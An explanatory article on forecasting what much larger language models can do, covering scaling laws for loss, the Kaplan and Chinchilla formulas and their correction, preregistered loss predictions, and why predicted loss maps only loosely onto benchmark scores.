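# Can the abilities of much larger AI systems be predicted in advance?

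## What would it mean to predict a system a thousand times larger?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2018, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger, with more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computation. A developer has to commit the money for a bigger model before anyone has seen what it can do. People disagree about how much anyone can know at that point about a system ten, a hundred or a thousand times the size of today's.

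It is fairly well established that a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, and researchers can extend the curve to estimate the error of a larger model. But they have mostly found out which new abilities come with the lower error, and at what size, by building the model and trying it.

### What grows when a model grows

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions or billions of stored numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, in a large collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs.

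Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. It is very close to 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as the blogger dynomight notes in *First principles on AI scaling*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains the six. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in that paper, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

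A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, or three factors of ten. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a developer can increase it a thousandfold in different ways, such as using a thousand times the parameters on the same amount of text, or about 32 times the parameters and 32 times the text. These are different systems, and "a thousand times larger" could mean either one.

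The compute a system uses to answer is separate from the compute used to train it. Producing a token takes two operations per parameter, or about 350 billion for GPT-3. Newer systems often write out long reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the compute used and can improve the answer without adding parameters.

### How to measure the result

The most direct measure of a model is its loss, the average error when it predicts text it was not trained on. If a model reads "She filled the kettle to make some" and gives a probability of 25% to the actual next word, "tea", its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. A better model that gave "tea" 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% would have a loss of 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over many thousands of words.

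Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four equally likely words. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as the loss. The loss cannot reach zero on real text, because what people write next can't be fully predicted from what they wrote before.

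People who use a model want to know whether it can translate a letter or find a bug, and they rarely care about its loss. Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score different models. A low loss doesn't guarantee a good benchmark score. In a simple example from dynomight, a model trained on garbage has a low loss because it gets good at predicting more garbage.

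### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, showed that it could do a little of many tasks for which nobody had trained it, and judged its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able". GPT-3 followed a year later with nearly the same design and over a hundred times as many parameters. Several tests appear in both papers:

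| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage (lower is better) | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Questions about a given document (CoQA, overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 |
| Factual questions from memory (Natural Questions, with examples in the prompt) | 4.1% | 29.9% |
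| English to French (BLEU, overlap with a human translation, with examples in the prompt) | 5 | 32.6 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, log-perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 3.58 to 3.02. That drop gives no indication that French translations would go from worse than word-by-word dictionary substitution to passable. Scale was only part of the reason for the improvement. OpenAI had filtered other languages out of GPT-2's training text, leaving about 10 megabytes of French, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English.

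Few-shot learning was the change that drew the most comment. A user could put a few worked examples into the prompt, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern with no further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. But a faint version of the ability was already visible in 2019, and some people noticed it. Radford and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 with example translations and got poor translations back. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test the hypothesis that learning from examples in the prompt would improve with scale, and they credit two co-authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish,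 with predicting that a giant model would bring continued gains.

Before GPT-3, one group of researchers concluded that making models orders of magnitude larger was not the way forward, because two leading models that differed in size by a factor of two differed by only 1.5% on LAMBADA. GPT-3 then beat the previous best accuracy on LAMBADA by 8 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them.

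The GPT-3 project allows a cleaner comparison. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest took about 1,400 times the training compute of the smallest, so researchers have already observed the effects of a thousandfold increase. The smaller models almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest was right 80% of the time. People were also shown short news articles, half written by humans and half by a model. They told them apart 76% of the time when the smallest model wrote them and 52% of the time when the largest did, where guessing would give 50%.

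None of the eight models could recover words that had been spelled backwards, and even the largest got under 1% right. The small models scored near zero on both this task and addition, so no one could have told from their scores that larger models would improve sharply only at addition. The models handle text in chunks larger than letters, which was a reason to expect spelling tasks to be hard. But that handicap also applied to other letter puzzles, such as removing stray punctuation from inside a word, and the largest model solved two thirds of those.

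### Three things to predict

It helps to ask what exactly a forecaster is trying to get right.

The loss is the easiest quantity to predict. Earlier work found that it falls along a simple curve, called a scaling law, as training compute grows. Brown and colleagues extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude of compute and found at most a slight departure from it.

A harder target is the score on an existing test. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with the size of the GPT-3 models, but progress on individual tests was less even. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose smoothly, while scores on addition did not. The forecaster at least knows what the test is and can score smaller models on it first.

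The hardest thing to predict is which new abilities will appear, and at what size. Forecasters have no list of tests to work from, so they will miss any ability that nobody has thought of. Such an ability may stay unknown even after training, until a user happens to type the right request. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) tried to show this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, using an application they think language models should not be used for. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants arrested in a Florida county and asked whether each person would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 63% for their largest model, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The models also picked up a racial bias much like that of COMPAS. Nobody had set out to build a recidivism predictor, and without the test it would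 have stayed unknown that the model could act as one, with roughly the same poor quality as COMPAS.

So a forecaster can predict the loss correctly without predicting anything about abilities. Many disagreements about whether AI is "predictable" arise because people are thinking of predicting different things.

### Smooth averages and surprising particulars

The classic statement of the problem is the same 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They describe two properties of large models that seem to conflict. General performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale, meaning that the loss falls along its curve and scores on many tasks tend, on average, to improve with it. But specific abilities can appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a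 given day because single points vary more than broad averages.

A model's overall loss can barely change even when one ability improves greatly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Suppose that sums make up one token in a million of the test text, and that loss on those tokens falls from 5 in a smaller model to zero in a larger one. The larger model would be perfect at sums where the smaller one was hopeless, but this would lower the overall loss by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on the curve.

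They give three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. Every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, but the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, models from DeepMind's Gopher family scored under 30% below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The third example is a set of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose very little as the parameter count grew a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the count doubled from 68 to 138 billion.

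These examples vary in strength. The Gopher models in the comparison differ in size by a factor of almost fifty, and without results for sizes in between, we can't tell a sudden jump from a steady climb. In the addition result, most of the rise happened between two models whose sizes differ by a factor of thirteen. The programming result has the most closely spaced sizes, but it also shows the smallest change. The examples establish that small models' scores can be a poor guide to large models' scores, but they are weaker evidence that the change was sudden. Whether such changes are ever sudden became the subject of a long debate.

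Ganguli and colleagues cared about this combination because of how it affects developers. Companies keep building large models because they know roughly how much general improvement a given sum will buy, which makes the investment fairly safe. But they don't know in advance all the abilities a model will have, including harmful ones.

### How strong is the claim that prediction fails?

"Nobody can predict what a much larger model will do" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

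The modest claim is that nobody can yet predict the abilities of much larger AI systems. A record of surprises supports this claim, but it would no longer be true if someone developed a method that reliably predicted new abilities.

A stronger reading is that only averages will ever be predictable, and particular abilities will not be, however good the methods get. The weather comparison seems to support this only weakly, because forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well and become less accurate as the date gets more distant. If abilities behaved the same way, one might be able to predict them at twice the present scale but not at a thousand times. The failure would then come from the size of the jump, and would not show that single abilities are inherently unpredictable.

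In the strongest sense, calling a system's abilities unpredictable means that no method could ever predict them, whatever the forecaster knew about the system. Failed forecasts can't establish this, however many there are, because each shows only that the methods in use at the time were not good enough. Establishing it would take an argument in principle, such as a proof that the only way to find out what the system will do is to run it.

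Ganguli and colleagues sometimes write as if they held one of the stronger views, as when they say that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". But their recommendations fit only the modest view, because there would be little point in looking for warning signs if none could exist. In their informal experience, abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They call for a systematic study of how often the jumps happen, on what kinds of task and why, and whether any leading indicators precede them. They also suggest working out what computations the networks perform, to help understand the jumps.

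## How accurately can a larger model's loss be predicted?

Since 2020, researchers have generally predicted the loss of larger models by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the larger size. The few forecasts they recorded before a large training run finished were very close to the actual loss. But small choices in how they fit the curve can change its predictions considerably when they extend it a hundredfold or more.

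### From small models to a curve

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers first choose a recipe, which covers the design of the network, the mix of text and the rules for adjusting everything else as the model grows. Second, they use that recipe to train models of several sizes. Third, they measure each model's loss on text that was not in its training data. Fourth, they choose a formula with a few unknown constants and use a computer to search for the values that bring it closest to the measured losses. They can then forecast a larger model's loss by putting its size into the formula.

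The usual formula for predicting loss is a power law, in which multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by 11%. A loss of 4.00 would fall to 3.56 after one increase, 3.17 after two and 2.82 after three. These points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a value by the same factor. Researchers can extend that line to predict a larger model's loss.

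Those percentages are realistic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found three power laws, one for each thing that might be in short supply:

| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶ | loss falls 5% |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵ | loss falls 6% |
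| Training compute (C), spent as well as possible | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰ | loss falls 3% |

Compute here is measured in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The small number at the end of each formula is the exponent, and a smaller exponent means the loss falls more slowly.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. This makes forecasting much easier, because the forecaster can ignore most details of the design. The researchers saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end, but pointed out that it would have to flatten eventually, since the loss on real text cannot reach zero.

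### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a team at DeepMind put model size and data into one formula and gave it a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants to fit. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team built to test it.

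E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, A/Nᵃ shrinks towards zero and B/Dᵇ stays the same. The formula applies when the model trains on each piece of text only once, so training on repeated data has to be modelled separately.

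Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

### Why the two papers disagreed about spending

Both teams asked how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into parameters, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation implies roughly 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues' implies roughly 32 times each.

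Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* describes one of DeepMind's methods for finding the best split between model size and amount of training text. The researcher fixes a compute budget and trains several models that each use all of it, from a small model with a lot of text to a large model with little. Plotted against model size, the losses form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best split for that budget. The researcher repeats this for other budgets, then draws a line through the lowest points to estimate the best split for budgets nobody has tried.

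Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate has come down by the time training stops. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through a run, when the rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. As a result, models trained with little compute seemed to need more text than they really did, and the need for text seemed to grow only slowly as compute increased.

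Model size also played a part, because the best split shifts slightly as models grow. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. Later researchers found another cause in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model.

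DeepMind tested its answer by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large and varied collection of text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times for one on the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model.

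A scaling law describes models trained with a particular recipe. OpenAI's curve correctly predicted that GPT-3's loss would keep falling, but a better recipe than OpenAI's could achieve a lower loss than the curve predicted.

### A hundredfold increase, worked through

Chinchilla itself makes a convenient starting point. Its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. With the published constants, the predicted loss comes out as follows:

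- 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 divided by 4,868 is 0.0835.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7 divided by 2,517 is 0.1632.
- Adding the irreducible loss gives 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937.

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute. The model-size term shrinks by a factor of 10⁰·³⁴, or 2.19, to 0.0382, and the data term by 10⁰·²⁸, or 1.91, to 0.0856. The predicted loss is 1.814, a fall of 0.123, or about 6%. If the developer used the whole hundredfold increase for more parameters and added no text, the loss would only fall to 1.871. Kaplan's compute law has no floor, so it would give a fall of 21% for any hundredfold increase in compute.

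The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these runs badly.

One clue was that DeepMind's estimate of the best split was implausibly precise, since that precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. Another was that the published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, the ratio its other two methods supported.

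Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. And the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, and they give different answers to the same question:

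| | Published, Chinchilla's size | Published, ten times both | Corrected, Chinchilla's size | Corrected, ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.6900 | 1.6900 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Model-size term | 0.0835 | 0.0382 | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Data term | 0.1632 | 0.0856 | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

With the published constants, the predicted reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase is 0.123, which is 40% more than the 0.088 predicted with the corrected ones. The gap between the two curves roughly doubles over the same range, from 0.037 to 0.072. The published formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.814, just below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could reach under the corrected formula.

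The disagreement is much larger when measured in compute. To reach a loss of 1.886, a developer would need a hundred times Chinchilla's compute according to the corrected formula, but less than five times according to the published one. Loss falls so slowly with added compute at this point that a modest error in the predicted loss leads to a huge error in the estimated compute.

Even the corrected constants are uncertain. The standard error on E is 0.03, a third of the gain from the hundredfold increase, and B could easily be 50% lower or higher than its stated value.

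### Forecasts made in advance

The best evidence comes from forecasts recorded before the result was known, because fitting old data is easier than predicting the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet. The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run. The actual loss fell almost on the curve.

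OpenAI's extrapolation to GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000 in compute, more than the thousandfold jump people usually ask about, but the circumstances were favourable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the smallest models used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, which gave OpenAI a very long stretch of curve to work from. OpenAI had also spent a large part of the project making sure that training behaved the same way at every size. It was predicting loss, which tends to be less noisy than other measures of performance, and the test text was its own computer code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and shows it on a chart, but gives no figure for the error.

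More recently, Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a family of models called Delphi and registered a prediction for the loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the prediction used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2% of the final loss, which would be an error of 0.004 on a loss of 2. An error of this size would hardly matter in the worked example, where the gain from a hundredfold increase was about twenty times as large, even with the corrected constants.

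Marin also preregistered a loss for a network of a different design, in which only 16 billion of the 129 billion parameters are active for any one token. The predicted loss was 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

These successful predictions came from teams that controlled the training recipe from the smallest model to the largest. An outsider would have found GPT-4's loss much harder to predict, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or training compute. It's also unclear how many private forecasts failed, since companies have little reason to publish their failures.

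*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* tests the predictions of more than 1,000 scaling laws fitted to existing models. Other things being equal, predictions were most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target model. Two models trained in the same way from different random starting points can end up with noticeably different results, so training several small models is sometimes better than training one larger one.

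A forecast also applies to a particular kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested their models on other text, such as books or Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on the training text. That would let a forecaster predict the loss on other text by shifting one curve up or down. But *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports that across 255 models, the gaps in loss between academic subjects and between regional varieties of English changed in different ways with scale. A forecast can therefore be right about the average loss but wrong about the loss on some kinds of text.

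### How much the fit can hide

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that a forecast made without mistakes can still be unreliable, because very different curves may fit the results from the same small models equally well.

One study used the standard method to fit the Chinchilla formula to each of four sets of published runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. It then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set of runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

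Some of this spread arose because the standard search procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. A better search does not always remove the spread. In an artificial example, two curves differed by a factor of 75 even though both had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits, and provide an algorithm that finds this range with a mathematical guarantee.

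Marin's error of 0.2% over the same 300-fold distance can be consistent with the factors of 14 to 146. Those factors compare the two most extreme curves, and a typical fit should land between them. They also measure differences in compute, and on a flat curve a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. But we can't tell from one accurate forecast how wide the range of equally good forecasts was, and a developer who publishes a single curve doesn't report that range.

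Ambiguity can also come from the choice of small models to train. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of giving every model the same number of tokens per parameter. If the ratio is always 20, then D = 20N, and the last term of the Chinchilla formula becomes B/(20N)ᵇ. The exponents a and b tend to be nearly equal, so both terms shrink at almost the same rate as N grows, and the data can only determine their sum. A large A with a small B fits as well as a small A with a large B. This matters little if the large model also gets 20 tokens per parameter. But many developers now train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run, and the forecast could be badly wrong for those models.

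The formula may also be wrong. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error at the most distant points was about three times its error inside the range of the fitted runs. When the fit used a sparser selection of runs, a formula that combines model size and data differently had a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error at those distant points. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer argue more generally that studies differ in their equation, training set-up and fitting method, and that each of these can change the conclusions.

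Some of Chinchilla's results have held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those of the networks it describes. When they refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, the constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

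They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number did little harm because the constant A absorbed the change. Adding the same number to every count did more harm because it changes small models' counts proportionally more than large models' counts, which bends the curve. As the added number went from its most negative to its most positive value, the exponent a rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the irreducible loss rose from 1.57 to 1.90.

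Schaeffer and colleagues call that change in the irreducible loss gentle and conclude that developers can keep relying on Chinchilla. That seems right for dividing up a budget, but it is less reassuring for predicting the loss of a much larger model, because the change is about three times the gain that the formulas give for a hundredfold increase. The distortions were extreme, though. The largest shifted each parameter count by about 40 million, and the smallest of DeepMind's models has only 42 million parameters.

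### Predictable, but is it good?

Loss can be predictable and still improve slowly as compute grows. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the straight lines on scaling graphs show very poor returns. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050, or one twentieth, so a developer has to double the compute twenty times, to about a million times the original amount, to halve the loss. This is hard to see on the graphs because their axes are stretched to fit the data, which puts a millionfold range of compute next to a twofold range of loss.

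Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which makes the required compute grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew anything like that fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted that developers had used a million times the compute and halved the error, but he worried about the next halving, which needs another factor of a million.

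The arithmetic is right, but by the published Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because 1.69 of its 1.94 is irreducible. Only the remaining 0.247 can be reduced, and in the worked example a hundredfold increase in compute cut it almost exactly in half, to 0.124. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* gives an exponent of about 0.05 when researchers fit the total loss without an irreducible term, and about 0.154 for the reducible part. With the second exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

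That is far less than a million, though still large. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review*, older theories of learning often predicted that the part of the loss above the floor would fall with an exponent of 1 or 1/2 as data grew, so halving it would take two or four times the data. With Chinchilla's published exponent it takes twelve times the data, and with the corrected exponent about seven. This way of counting also depends on the estimate of the floor, which is one of the less certain numbers in the fit.

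Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, objects that the practical burden depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent, and that progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Ord had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that better algorithms might cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, but that the next improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

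A stronger reply is that a small fall in loss may matter a lot, because loss is an average per token and small improvements compound over a passage. A fall of 0.088, the corrected figure for a hundredfold increase, means that the model gives the right token about 9% more probability on average. A 100-token paragraph then becomes more than six thousand times as probable under the model.

Gopher and Chinchilla are an example. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's log-perplexity was 1.97, 4% lower than Gopher's 2.05. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60.0%, and 82.3% against 71.6% on a set of reading-comprehension questions from high-school exams. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm slightly, which may account for some of these differences.

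Ord largely grants the point. He thinks the financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures, and that a company could reasonably spend thousands of times more than anyone had before if the resulting system could do a large share of human work. But that argument depends on what the system can do, which a scaling law for loss does not predict. Even Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven, and it scored lower than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

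## Does a predicted loss tell how well the model will score on tasks?

A model's task scores can be only partly predicted from its predicted loss. Loss and test scores generally improve together, and researchers have predicted the scores of models a few times larger than the ones they had, typically to within a few percentage points. Results are more mixed for much larger models. The two successful forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute both depended on conditions that a forecaster will often lack.

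### Two ways to predict a score

The common method is to predict the larger model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into a test score using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of existing models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. Meta predicted the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions and converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

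The S shape comes from the limits of the test. If each question has four options, weak models score about 25% by guessing, whatever their loss, and no model can score above 100%, so all of the improvement has to happen between those two scores.

The one-step method leaves out the loss and fits accuracy directly to training compute. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, propose the formula

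−log(Q) = A/Cᵃ

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and a are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 0.2 and a model scores 20%. The negative logarithm of 0.20 is 1.61. Ten times the compute divides this by 10⁰·², or 1.58, which leaves 1.02 and an accuracy of 36%. A hundred times the compute gives 53%, and a thousand times gives 67%.

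### How a small error in the loss grows

The two-step method has a weakness that is easiest to see with numbers. Here is an invented four-option test on which accuracy depends on the loss L:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(40(L − 1.85)))

A forecaster who predicts a loss of 1.85 will predict an accuracy of 62%. If the loss turns out to be 1.87, the model will score 48%, and if it is 1.83, 77%. An error of about 1% in the predicted loss therefore makes the predicted accuracy wrong by 14 or 15 percentage points.

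The two versions of the Chinchilla formula gave losses of 1.814 and 1.886 for a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. On this test, those losses correspond to scores of 86% and 39%. Even an error as small as Marin's, 0.004 on a loss of about 2, would change the score by three points on the steepest part of the curve, though by almost nothing on the flat parts. Real tests differ in how steeply scores change with loss. With 10 in place of 40 in the score formula, an error of 0.02 would change the score by less than four points.

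The forecaster also has to know where the steep part of the curve is, and it may not be visible in the scores of small models. Suppose every available model has a loss of 1.95 or more. On the invented test, they would all score between 25% and 26.4% if the steep part were centred on 1.85, and between 25% and 25.2% if it were centred on 1.80. Luck alone moves the score on a thousand-question test by more than a percentage point, so nobody could tell from these scores which curve was right. Yet at a loss of 1.85, the first curve gives a score of 62% and the second gives 34%.

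The one-step method has the same problem when small models score close to the minimum. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-curve to the two smallest models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the largest model, but that model scored 12%.

When the small models do score above chance, the one-step method seems to be more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues tried both methods on the same models and found an average error of 1.5 percentage points for their one-step formula and 4.4 to 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

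That can't be the whole explanation, because the second step introduces errors of its own. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave an S-curve each model's true later loss, so the first step had no error. The curve's predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks.

### Why models with the same loss can score differently

For multiple-choice tests, part of the reason is the scoring method. A language model gives some probability to each listed option and the rest to all other ways the text could continue. The usual scoring program takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

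A model's loss on the right answer is not enough to predict its score on multiple-choice questions, because the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives 10% to the right option and 5% to the most tempting wrong one, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives 20% to the right option but 30% to the wrong one, perhaps because it has learned a popular misconception. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.61 instead of 2.30, but it gets the question wrong.

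In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, but for only 40% when the score was that probability as a share of the total for the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

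Some researchers argue that sudden abilities are an artefact of right-or-wrong scoring, so a popular remedy is to use a graded measure instead. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that one such measure, the Brier score, was hardly easier to predict, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. They suggest fitting scaling laws to those probabilities too.

Their result concerns single questions, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of them. Some of the irregularity will cancel out in the average, so scores should be more predictable than these correlations suggest. The mechanism also doesn't apply to tasks where the model writes its own answer.

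A predicted loss can also be a poor guide to task scores if the training data changes. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can show about large ones, loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the size and design of the network change. That condition is hard to meet for a much larger model, because by the Chinchilla rule a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times the text, and a developer may not be able to find that much more of the same kind. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the models still improved predictably at general questions but did no better than chance at mathematics and programming.

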